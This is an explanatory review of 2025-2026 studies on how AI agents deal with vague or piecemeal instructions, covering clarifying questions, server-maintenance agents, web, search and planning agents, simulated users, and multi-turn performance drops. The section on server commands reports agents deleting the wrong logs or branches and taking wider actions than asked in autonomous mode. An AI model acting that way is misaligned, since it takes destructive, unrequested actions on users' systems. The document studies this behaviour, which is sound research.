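A question about an important detail is wasted if the user doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* therefore also compared questions that users could and couldn't answer. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions about 500 shortened reports. A question counted as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. The researchers then looked for features that were more common in the answerable questions, and grouped them into four pieces of advice:

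| Advice | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | The list of function calls that led to a crash | The order in which internal components run |
| Ask for an exact value | Which Python version are you using? | Which version would be best? |
| Ask for the smallest useful example | A ten-line script that shows the problem | A description of the whole system |
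| Ask about something the user can do or see | The output of a test command | What would happen after a redesign |

The differences between the two groups were small, so these are only tendencies. The definition also favours what people already put in bug reports. A question about a test command's output would count as unanswerable if the user had never pasted that output into the report, even if they could run the command in ten seconds. A question can also count as answerable when a real user may have forgotten what they wrote.

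Even so, the advice applies to other work too. The owner of the log server can say how many days of logs they want to keep, or paste the warning that the disk is full. They are less likely to know how the server's clean-up program decides which file to delete first, and the agent can look that up.

Strong models ask many questions that fail this test. In a separate run on 250 reports, GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, and only 37% of them were answerable. For a bug that put unwanted spaces into PDF files, it asked the user for an intermediate file. It also asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system's automatic spacing, which few people who report a formatting bug would know.

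About two answerable questions were still enough to make a large difference. The same Seed OSS agent did all the coding, so only the questions changed:

| Source of the questions | Questions per report | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| None needed, complete report | – | 41.6% |

GPT-5's questions recovered 69% of the loss. GPT-5 nano asked as many questions and got nearly as large a share of them answered, but recovered only 38%. The test had 250 tasks, so some of that difference could be chance. A small model that the researchers trained to ask questions matched GPT-5 while asking three per report instead of five, so at least some of GPT-5's questions were unnecessary.

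As models asked more questions per bug report, the success rate levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. This may be partly because models are likely to ask more about bugs that are hard to understand, which are also harder to fix. A fairer test would vary the question limit on the same reports and see where the success rate stops rising.

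## Guessing by web, tool-using and planning agents

A coding agent's wrong guess usually ends up in a code change that someone can still reject. But when an agent runs a server, fills in an order form or schedules drivers, its guess may take effect before the user learns that the instructions left something out.

### Server commands with vague targets

Ji and colleagues tested what agents do with vague requests for server and software maintenance, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. In each of their 69 task families, the files, tools and correct action stay the same, and only the wording changes. The wording varies across four levels of clarity about the action, four about the target and two about how far a mistake would spread, which gives 32 prompts per family and 2,208 in total.

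After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state and records what the agent did. On the log server, the outcomes would look like this:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Safe success | The agent deletes only the logs the user meant |
| Wrong target | It deletes the database's logs when the user meant the web server's |
| Wider action than asked | It empties the whole log directory |
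| No action | It asks which logs the user means, refuses, or only lists what it would delete |

In a single run, an agent can both act on the wrong target and take a wider action than asked. The next table shows outcomes as shares of all runs for the five combinations of scaffold and model. The "no action" column is what remains after subtracting safe successes and violations. Ji and colleagues also publish a higher figure for unfinished runs, but using it would make the outcomes add up to more than 115%.

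| Scaffold and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Wider action | Either violation | No action | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 37% | 32% | 44% | 46% | 17% | 2% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 20% | 31% | 32% | 43% | 11% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 24% | 31% | 33% | 52% | 32% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 16% | 26% | 28% | 52% | 38% |
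| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 13% | 25% | 27% | 52% | 45% |

The agents did something the user hadn't asked for in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted. That amounts to 27–46% of all runs, but the paper's abstract incorrectly gives 56–68% as the share of all runs.

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most violations, because it acted in 83% of its runs. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would rank it first.

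A vague target did by far the most damage. These figures cover only the runs in which an agent acted, pooled across the five combinations:

| What the wording changed | Safe success | Wrong target | Wider action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, clearest to vaguest | 68% → 9% | 10% → 75% | 31% → 87% |
| Intended action, clearest to vaguest | 51% → 29% | 32% → 50% | 47% → 66% |
| Possible damage, contained to widespread | 42% → 43% | 37% → 38% | 55% → 54% |

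An agent can often work out a vaguely worded action if it knows the target. When several objects fit the description, the agent can't tell from the server which one the user meant, so it has to guess if it acts. But vague targets don't explain every violation, since almost a third of the actions went further than necessary even when the target was clearly named.

The possible damage barely changed how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems, even though asking is much more valuable when a mistake can't be undone. This comparison has only two levels and depends on a few words in the prompt, so a stronger warning might have had more effect.

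Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but not when the possible damage was greater. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent something concrete to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while a request that merely sounds dangerous has no obvious missing fact. How often an agent asked also depended on the scaffold. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do.

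### How autonomous mode affects these results

All of these agents ran in fully autonomous mode, which executes commands without asking for approval. With approval prompts, a user would see the branch name before the agent deleted the branch and could prevent some of the mistakes. It's hard to say how many, since users approve nearly all such prompts.

Autonomous mode may also discourage questions, because an agent running unattended has reason to expect no reply. But Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions in 38–45% of its runs in the same mode, so the mode can't fully explain why DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 2%.

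The results therefore point to a risk in leaving these agents unsupervised on production systems, but Ji and colleagues caution against using them to predict accidents where people approve each command. The models were also well behind the best of late 2026. The risk depends on the system as well as the wording of the request. Agents went further than asked in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure tasks, compared with 14–38% on other types of task. Changing one setting on these shared systems can affect services that the user never mentioned.

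### Web and phone agents

Models differ just as much in office work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on underspecified tasks in a simulated company, giving each a tool for asking questions and running 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came about halfway through the session on average. By then, an agent may already have based much of its work on an assumption.

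Agents that operate a phone ask too little, and they also ask for things they could have looked up. *iPrefBench* (October 2026) separates details that only the user knows from those an agent can infer from the user's history. The best agent tested obtained 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. Depending on the agent, 23–40% of the questions were unnecessary.

An agent can get a purchase or booking right by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (November 2026), which tests agents that use websites based on what a user sees, reviewed 112 runs on tasks that called for a clarifying question. The agents chose the right item in 78 runs. In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose, and the user had answered a question first in only three. Still, 69 correct guesses in 112 runs is a fairly good record, so the agents were probably picking up on weak clues. That may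 be good enough for a shopping basket that the user reviews before paying.

Missing details are not the main reason web agents fail when people phrase requests in their own way. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks, about half of them searches on live sites and half actions on copies of real sites. GPT-5.6 Terra reworded each task as users of different ages, incomes and levels of expertise might, sometimes leaving out details or adding wishes. The tested models could ask up to five questions.

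With the original instructions, the agents met 69% of the requirements on average. With the reworded requests, they met 44%. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 cases in which rewording lowered the score:

| Main cause of the lower score | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user said but got it wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The user had asked the agent to stop before the last step | 11.2% |
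| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user said | 2.1% |

The 17.1% may understate the role of missing details, because a user can mention a requirement so vaguely that the agent still has to guess what it means. The 11.2% are not really failures. In one case, the user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. MiniMax M3 stopped as requested, and the user gave it full marks, but the automatic check counted the run as a failure because it hadn't sent the offer.

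The agents asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and just 24% of those questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. Its score on reworded requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user replied with conditions that weren't in the instructions.

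### Searching when only the user knows

An agent that notices several possible answers may keep searching even if no web page can show which one the user meant. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies this with DiscoBench, a test of 211 search questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several steps to answer. The researchers made one to three of the steps in each question ambiguous or factually wrong. For example, a question might ask who composed the music for a studio's 2019 game when the studio released two games that year. An agent that picks the wrong game will give the wrong composer even if it searches correctly from then on.

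Tao and colleagues tested 11 models from the first half of 2026. With a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 71.4% when the questions were unambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 40.8% when the questions were ambiguous. Ambiguity therefore accounts for much of the difficulty, although the searches are hard even without it.

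The researchers then compared what agents did at the ambiguous steps. Averaged over nine models, the shares of steps they got right were:

| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed without much searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Every model did better when it asked than when it guessed. However, the simulated user had a prepared clue for each ambiguity, and a real person might not remember the detail that resolves it. The small difference between the two kinds of guessing is weaker evidence, because agents probably search more when a step is hard, so the extra searching may not have made their guesses worse. It still took time and didn't tell them what the user meant.

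Agents were better at noticing factual errors than names that fitted several people or things. A false date conflicts with what the agent finds, but when two games fit the same name, either one looks like a good answer on its own. Asking often and asking well were separate skills. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, yet about 95% of them addressed the ambiguity.

Huang and colleagues found a similar waste of effort among agents that work with files and other tools. The agents processed 181,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run when the request was ambiguous about which files or sources to use, compared with 107,000 when the request was complete. Even so, their success rate was only 27.8% with ambiguous requests, compared with 76.5% with complete ones. Huang and colleagues think the agents spent much of the extra effort finding and comparing possible sources.

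By an optimistic estimate, full answers to the agents' questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing, because the agents rarely asked about constraints.

### Planning with missing facts

A planning agent has to find out which missing facts would change the plan. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and some records. An operator, usually a simulated user, knows facts that the records lack, such as that a truck broke down this morning. The agent asks questions, submits a plan and can revise it up to twice if the operator rejects it.

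These tasks have exact answers, so a solver, a program that finds the best plan, can measure what each fact is worth. Tang and colleagues give a plan a loss of 1 if it can't work. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a missing fact is the loss that the safest plan still risks while the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true:

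regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Suppose a driver may have to be back by 10:00. A long route has a loss of 0 if the driver is free all morning and 1 if not. A short route has a loss of 0.2 if the driver is free and 0 if not. The worst-case loss is 1 for the long route and 0.2 for the short one, so the regret is 0.2. Unlike the value-of-information rule, this calculation needs no probabilities, because it uses only the worse case for each route.

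Some facts sound important but have no regret, because asking about them would not improve the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. Tang and colleagues paired many useful facts with similar ones that have no regret. In a task with two vehicles, for example, knowing that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 improves the decision, but knowing that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 does not.

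| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Loss of final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their plans could not work, so most of the first plans failed for lack of information.

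The agents were only slightly better at finding useful facts than useless ones. The models other than GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked, learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. On 17 larger tasks, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the useless ones.

The test makes finding these facts harder than it would often be at work. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the broken-down truck. Tang and colleagues also designed the tasks so that an agent could not find the best plan without the hidden facts, which makes failure more likely than in ordinary scheduling. The comparison between useful and useless facts is more informative than the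 failure rates, because the same rules applied to both kinds of fact.

Agents fixed many plans after the operator rejected them, even without asking good questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked hardly any questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. Rejection helps only if someone checks the plan before the drivers leave.

### Simulated users compared with real people

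Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They compared these sessions with runs in which a language model with a simple prompt played the operator.

| | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% |
| Average length of a reply, in characters | 24 | 35 |
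| First plans that could not work | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plans that could not work | 7.6% | 6.1% |

People often just said a plan was wrong, while the simulated user almost always told the agent how to fix it. The simulated user therefore makes recovery from a bad guess look easier than it is. It also seems to have made asking look less useful, because the agent's first plans were better with people, who revealed slightly more facts per reply (1.36 compared with 1.24). The final results were close, and with only 22 tasks the small difference could be chance.

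The people in this study were not professional dispatchers. They could see the hidden facts and whether each plan would work. Real operators may overlook a bad plan or forget to mention a fact, but they may also volunteer information nobody asked for.

A much larger comparison found that simulated users usually make agents look better. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service problems to an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The simulators tended to give complete details up front, whereas a customer might just ask for help with a return. For instance, only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short messages, compared with 29% of people's.

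Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks and found that simulated runs underestimated its success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. Participants in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the agent had failed every simulated run, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of them. The researchers chose the first group because the agent had failed five simulated runs in a row. It would probably succeed on a few of those tasks in new simulated runs, so some of the first difference comes from how the tasks were chosen. Across all difficulty levels, the average success rate was 45.2% with people and 50% in the simulated runs.

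A single simulated user also can't represent all users. In the same study, speakers of Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of tasks and speakers of African American Vernacular English in 39.4%. The agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the user changed.

These errors matter a lot for measuring how much an agent gains by asking. The full-information and no-interaction settings often involve no simulated user, so the simulator's errors change only the score with interaction, and the measured gain is off by the same amount. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks with full information, 30% with nobody to ask and 45% with a simulated user. It seems to recover half of what it lost from missing information. If it would solve only 40% with real people, it would recover a third.

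The gains in *Ambig-SWE* may be too high for this reason, since its simulated user was GPT-4o. Those in *HiL-Bench*, which has a stricter simulated user, may be too low. Comparisons between agents that face the same simulator are probably more reliable than the size of the gains, but even a ranking can favour agents that suit that simulator. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller, varied set of the tasks to check whether the ranking holds. They studied only customer service, so their results may not apply to coding, where a developer who answers questions may know the project far better than a customer knows a shop's systems.

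## Instructions that arrive over several turns

In most of the experiments so far, the agent received one incomplete instruction and learned the missing details only if it asked. In a conversation, the user may supply those details without being asked. A user who typed "remove the old logs from the server" might add a minute later that the security records have to stay, and then that "old" means 90 days. An agent that never asks can still get everything it needs, but by then it may have written a clean-up script that assumes 30 days, and it would have to notice which parts of the script are now wrong.

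Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that language models do much worse when they receive information in pieces than when they receive it all at once. The researchers, from Microsoft and Salesforce, first released the study in May 2025, and it won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026.

### A snowball problem in five pieces

One of the test problems comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The original gives all the facts at once, but the researchers split it into five messages:

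1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs per hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the fourth message will calculate 60 / 20 = 3 hours. That answer fits the first four messages, but it relies on the unstated assumption that Jay loses no snowballs. According to the fifth message, Jay loses two every 15 minutes, or 8 per hour, so he gains only 20 − 8 = 12 per hour and needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours.

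This should be easy for a model that starts again from the facts, but one that tries to repair its first answer might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, add the 1.2 hours it takes to make 24 more, and output 4.2 hours. That is still wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

### How a sharded conversation works

Laban and colleagues call each piece a shard, and a test conversation that reveals at most one shard per turn is a sharded conversation. A language model split each instruction and reworded the pieces as chat messages. The researchers then reviewed every set by hand. The first shard always states the goal, and the others must make sense in any order.

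They also checked that the rewording had not lost anything. They ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of all the shards, and ten times as a shuffled list. If either list scored below 80% of the original, they dropped the instruction.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user and has the whole instruction. On each turn, it picks the shard that best fits the conversation, so a model that asks how many snowballs Jay wants gets the answer "60". Whenever the model gives a full answer, a program scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out.

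Each conversation is scored by its best answer, so saying "3 hours" too early does not in itself lower the score. The model gets several attempts, while a model with full information gets only one. Asking questions can change the order in which details arrive but not the pace, because the reply to a message with five questions still contains only one shard. A model therefore does well mainly by waiting or by revising its answers properly.

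The models had no warning that the details would arrive in stages. In a separate test, telling them so raised scores by only about 1%.

The full experiment tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions from six kinds of task. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three settings: with full information, with all the shards at once, and in a sharded conversation, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

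### How far scores fell

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces. The table shows scores out of 100 for two of the strongest models.

| Task | What the model produces | GPT-4.1, full information | GPT-4.1, sharded | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full information | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database | A database query | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
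| Actions | Commands to other software | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Maths | A number | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Caption | A sentence about a table | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

Laban and colleagues report that scores fell from about 90 points to 65, a drop of 28%, and that the average relative drop was 39%. To get the second figure, they divided each model's sharded score by its full-information score on each task and averaged the ratios. This gives every task equal weight, however low its scores. For instance, GPT-4.1 lost only 13 points on summaries, but that was half of its score.

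The 39% figure matches the published scores, but the 90 and 65 are harder to reproduce from them. Across all models and tasks, scores average about 66 with full information and 39 in sharded conversations. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the averages are about 84 and 49. The 90 and 65 fit a strong model better than an average one. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94 to 63 on those four tasks.

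The rewording explains little of the drop. When the models received all the shards at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95% of their full-information performance. Three weaker models kept only 86–92%, but even they lost far more when the same shards arrived one at a time.

Stronger models lost about as large a share of their performance as weaker ones. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its full-information performance and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better. DeepSeek-R1 kept 61% and o3 kept 64%, both close to the average for all 15 models. Both reasoning models date from the first half of 2025, so these results are weak evidence about later ones.

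### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can hide very different behaviour. Laban and colleagues therefore used the ten runs of each instruction to calculate three measures. If the runs have scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, each between 0 and 100, then:

average performance *P* = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n*

aptitude *A* = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability *U* = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

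Aptitude is how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. A model that scores 60 on every run has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. A model that scores 100 on six runs out of ten and 0 on the other four has the same average, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Trying again will often help with the second model, whose answers are either perfect or useless, but not with the first, whose answers are always mediocre.

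The researchers average these measures over many instructions. In their worked example, a model attempts ten instructions ten times each, and its average falls from 90 to 60. The fall can happen in several ways:

| Results on the ten instructions | *P* | *A* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: nine always succeed, one never does | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Six always succeed, four never do | 60 | 60 | 0 |
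| Nine succeed on six or seven runs out of ten, one never does | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Three always succeed, five succeed on six runs out of ten, two never do | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The paper gives an unreliability of 60 for the last row, but five instructions with mixed results out of ten make 50.

The real results look most like that last row. In sharded conversations, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. These percentages make the contrast look larger than it is, because unreliability started from a much lower number. In points, the averages for the 15 models are:

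| | Full information | Sharded |
|---|---|---|
| Good run (90th percentile) | 76.2 | 64.5 |
| Bad run (10th percentile) | 52.7 | 14.6 |
| Unreliability | 23.5 | 49.9 |

Good runs got about 12 points worse and bad runs about 38 points worse. With full information, the stronger models were also more reliable, but in sharded conversations nearly all models had an unreliability of around 50.

However, higher unreliability may only mean that a model finds every conversation somewhat harder. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, unreliability tends to rise whenever a high success rate falls towards 50%. A model with a 90% chance of success on every run would have at least two successes and two failures in ten runs on about 26% of instructions. With a 60% chance, that share would be 95%. The measures do show that models seldom lose the ability to solve a problem altogether, so a user whose conversation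 has gone wrong may well succeed in a new one.

Some of the variation comes from randomness in how models choose words, which developers can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. In the earlier version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) lowered it from 1 to 0 for GPT-4o. With full information, this cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, unreliability was still about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

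### How many turns it takes

Few people reveal a task one fact at a time, so Laban and colleagues also tested larger pieces. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each and grouped the shards into one to eight messages. Splitting an instruction across two messages instead of one was enough to raise GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 and GPT-4o-mini's from 32 to 45.

The researchers conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference as long as there is more than one. Their results only partly support this, since GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, reaching 71 with eight messages. They also note that these instructions were more complex than the average instruction in the main experiment, where most had three to five pieces, so splitting a simpler instruction in two might do less harm.

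Extra turns alone don't cause the drop. In a translation test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when they received a German document two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. Each new message added sentences to translate without changing the earlier ones. But in the snowball problem, the last message changes the whole answer. Similarly, learning that "old" means 90 days changes which log files the script should delete, while a request to clean up a second server would leave the first script intact.

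Laban and colleagues believe that their simulation underestimates the problem in real use. Their simulated user states the goal at once and has revealed everything by the end. Real people often don't. In an earlier experiment that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had a complete instruction in front of them passed on all of it only 34% of the time. But the simulation also makes the task harder in some ways, because the simulated user rarely corrects a mistake. A real user who read "3 hours" might reply that the model had forgotten about melting. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

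The researchers attribute the drop mainly to models answering too early and then relying on those answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes it to a mismatch between what users mean and what models understand.

### A retest with newer models

Laban's team later repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10–20%.

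The overall improvement may be even smaller than it looks. The original 39% drop compares sharded conversations with the original instructions. The new drop, as The Decoder describes it, compares them with a single message containing all the shards. By that measure, the original drop would be about 36%.

A drop of a third is still large for models that were much better at the tasks themselves. But the retest came before the sharp rise in *HiL-Bench* scores in the second half of 2026, so the leading models in December may have had a smaller drop.

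### Systems that search for documents

Many chat assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In September, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the sharding method to such systems in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*. They split 750 questions that require several linked facts into clues, one of which describes something as "created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire". Ten models answered the questions in 1.5 million simulated conversations, with seven search methods and also without searching.

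Handa and Azad scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. When each search used all of the user's messages so far, scores averaged 5.1 points (11.7%) lower in sharded conversations than with full information. When each search used only the latest message, the drop was 16.3%. Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

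These drops are smaller than the 39% that Laban and colleagues found, and they have a different cause. The systems that searched lost about 5.8 points even when they received all the clues in one message. Spreading the clues over several turns recovered about 0.6 points. A clue about a voice actor is a worse search query than a name, and each new turn gives the system another chance to find documents it missed.

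The models also failed to combine evidence across turns, a problem that the extra searches hide. Even when they had found every document they needed in both versions, they scored 11.6 points lower on the sharded one.

Some models lost much less than others. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, lost only 0.7 points on average, although its unreliability nearly doubled. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both settings but lost 5.4 points. With full information, Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points more than Gemma, but in sharded conversations the two were about level. A developer who compared these two models on ordinary test scores would wrongly expect Llama to do better in conversation too.

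Gemma's result shows that a large drop in average performance isn't inevitable. But the task was easier in one respect, because each answer was a short fact. A model can correct a wrong name in a later reply much more easily than it can rework a long program.

### Follow-up questions from patients

Real conversations also contain unplanned questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, March 2026) takes such questions from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. Five models answered the patients' questions in 238 threads, one after another, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the professional's.

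GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 16.2 points less on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 72.3 and lost 25 points. Across the five models, the share of wrong answers roughly tripled between the first question and the third.

This decline is harder to interpret than the one in sharded conversations, because there is no version in which the model gets all the information at once. Follow-up questions may simply be harder. The patients were also replying to a professional, not to the model. If the professional had recommended a blood test and the patient asked how soon to get it, a model that had recommended something else would have trouble making sense of the question.

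Munnangi and Savage also report that, depending on the model, a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely on the turn after another wrong answer. This could be because early mistakes mislead the model later, or because some patients' problems are difficult from start to finish.

### Code that stops working

In programming, later messages often add requirements to code that already works. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models can make such changes without breaking anything. The study used 542 short Python tasks and six models, all well behind the best of 2026. The first message contained the whole original task, and each of the next seven asked for a change. The researchers ran the original tests after every reply. The table gives the average share of those tests that the code passed.

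| Turn | Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the function | 90.2% | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| 2 | Reject invalid inputs | 79.9% | 81.3% | 63.0% |
| 3 | Accept more kinds of input | 75.9% | 80.4% | 49.5% |
| 4 | Store results for reuse | 75.1% | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| 5 | Add a new function | 75.1% | 78.5% | 47.8% |
| 6 | Turn the code into a class | 74.9% | 78.5% | 47.4% |
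| 7 | Add logging and statistics | 74.8% | 78.3% | 47.7% |
| 8 | Make it faster | 72.4% | 75.8% | 31.6% |

By the last turn, the code passed fewer tests than at the start on 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model. Of the tasks that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had solved perfectly at first, just under half ended with code that failed at least one test, but no more than 3% ended with code that failed every test.

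For most models, the largest losses came in the second or third turn, when the user asked for stricter checks and then for more flexible input. In both requests, the user told the model to keep accepting previously valid inputs but didn't list them. A function that adds up a list of numbers, for example, might reasonably accept an empty list or reject it. A careful programmer could ask which was right or look for existing tests. The models had not seen all of the tests, and they had nobody to ask because the eight messages were fixed in advance.

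Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand. In 55.7% of them, the new code conflicted with something the earlier code had to do. The most common conflict was a new check that rejected inputs the function should still have accepted. The model lost track of an earlier requirement in only 21.1%.

Ma and colleagues then ran the original tests during the conversation. If a change made more tests fail, the model went back to the last working version and tried once more. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate from 75.8% to 87.9%. The same tests triggered the retries and produced the final score, so the gain would probably be smaller in a real project, where tests cover only some of what the user wants.

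## Why models hold on to early assumptions

Models do almost as well when given the same facts in a single list, so something about the sharded conversation itself must cause the drop. Laban and colleagues mainly blame early answers. Others put more blame on how people phrase their messages and on users who never object to a wrong answer. Models should wait or start afresh if early answers are the main problem, but they need to interpret their users better if the main problem is misunderstanding.

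### What the conversation logs show

Laban and colleagues sorted their simulated conversations by when the model first gave a full answer. They could do this only for the Python and maths tasks, because on the other four tasks models usually answered in the first turn.

| When the model first gave a full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the turns | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
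| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when they first answered in the last fifth of a conversation than in the first. GPT-4o's average rose from 36.0 to 90.4. But DeepSeek-R1 scored higher when it first answered in the fourth fifth (66.4) than in the last (50.2).

These figures don't prove that early answers cause failure, because the groups contain different kinds of conversation. If "the first fifth" is taken literally, a conversation needs at least five turns for its first turn to fall there, so that group would contain only longer conversations, which tend to have more details to get right. A conversation also ends as soon as the model answers correctly. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, every correct first answer would fall in the last fifth, and the other groups would contain only conversations whose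 first answer was wrong.

The models' answers also grew longer with each attempt. By the end of a sharded conversation, they were 20–300% longer than answers written with full information. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 with full information, and correct database queries averaged 129, compared with 113. Both settings end with the same requirements, so the extra length suggests that models leave parts of old attempts in place. On the log server, for example, a script might still check for a 30-day limit that nobody asked for. The extra length doesn't show that leftover parts cause errors, since the correct programs passed their tests.

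Models also neglected what users told them in the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents in each turn. After eight turns, 20% of the citations in the summaries pointed to documents from the last turn and only 8% to documents from the second and third. This differs from keeping an early answer, because the model overlooks something the user provided.

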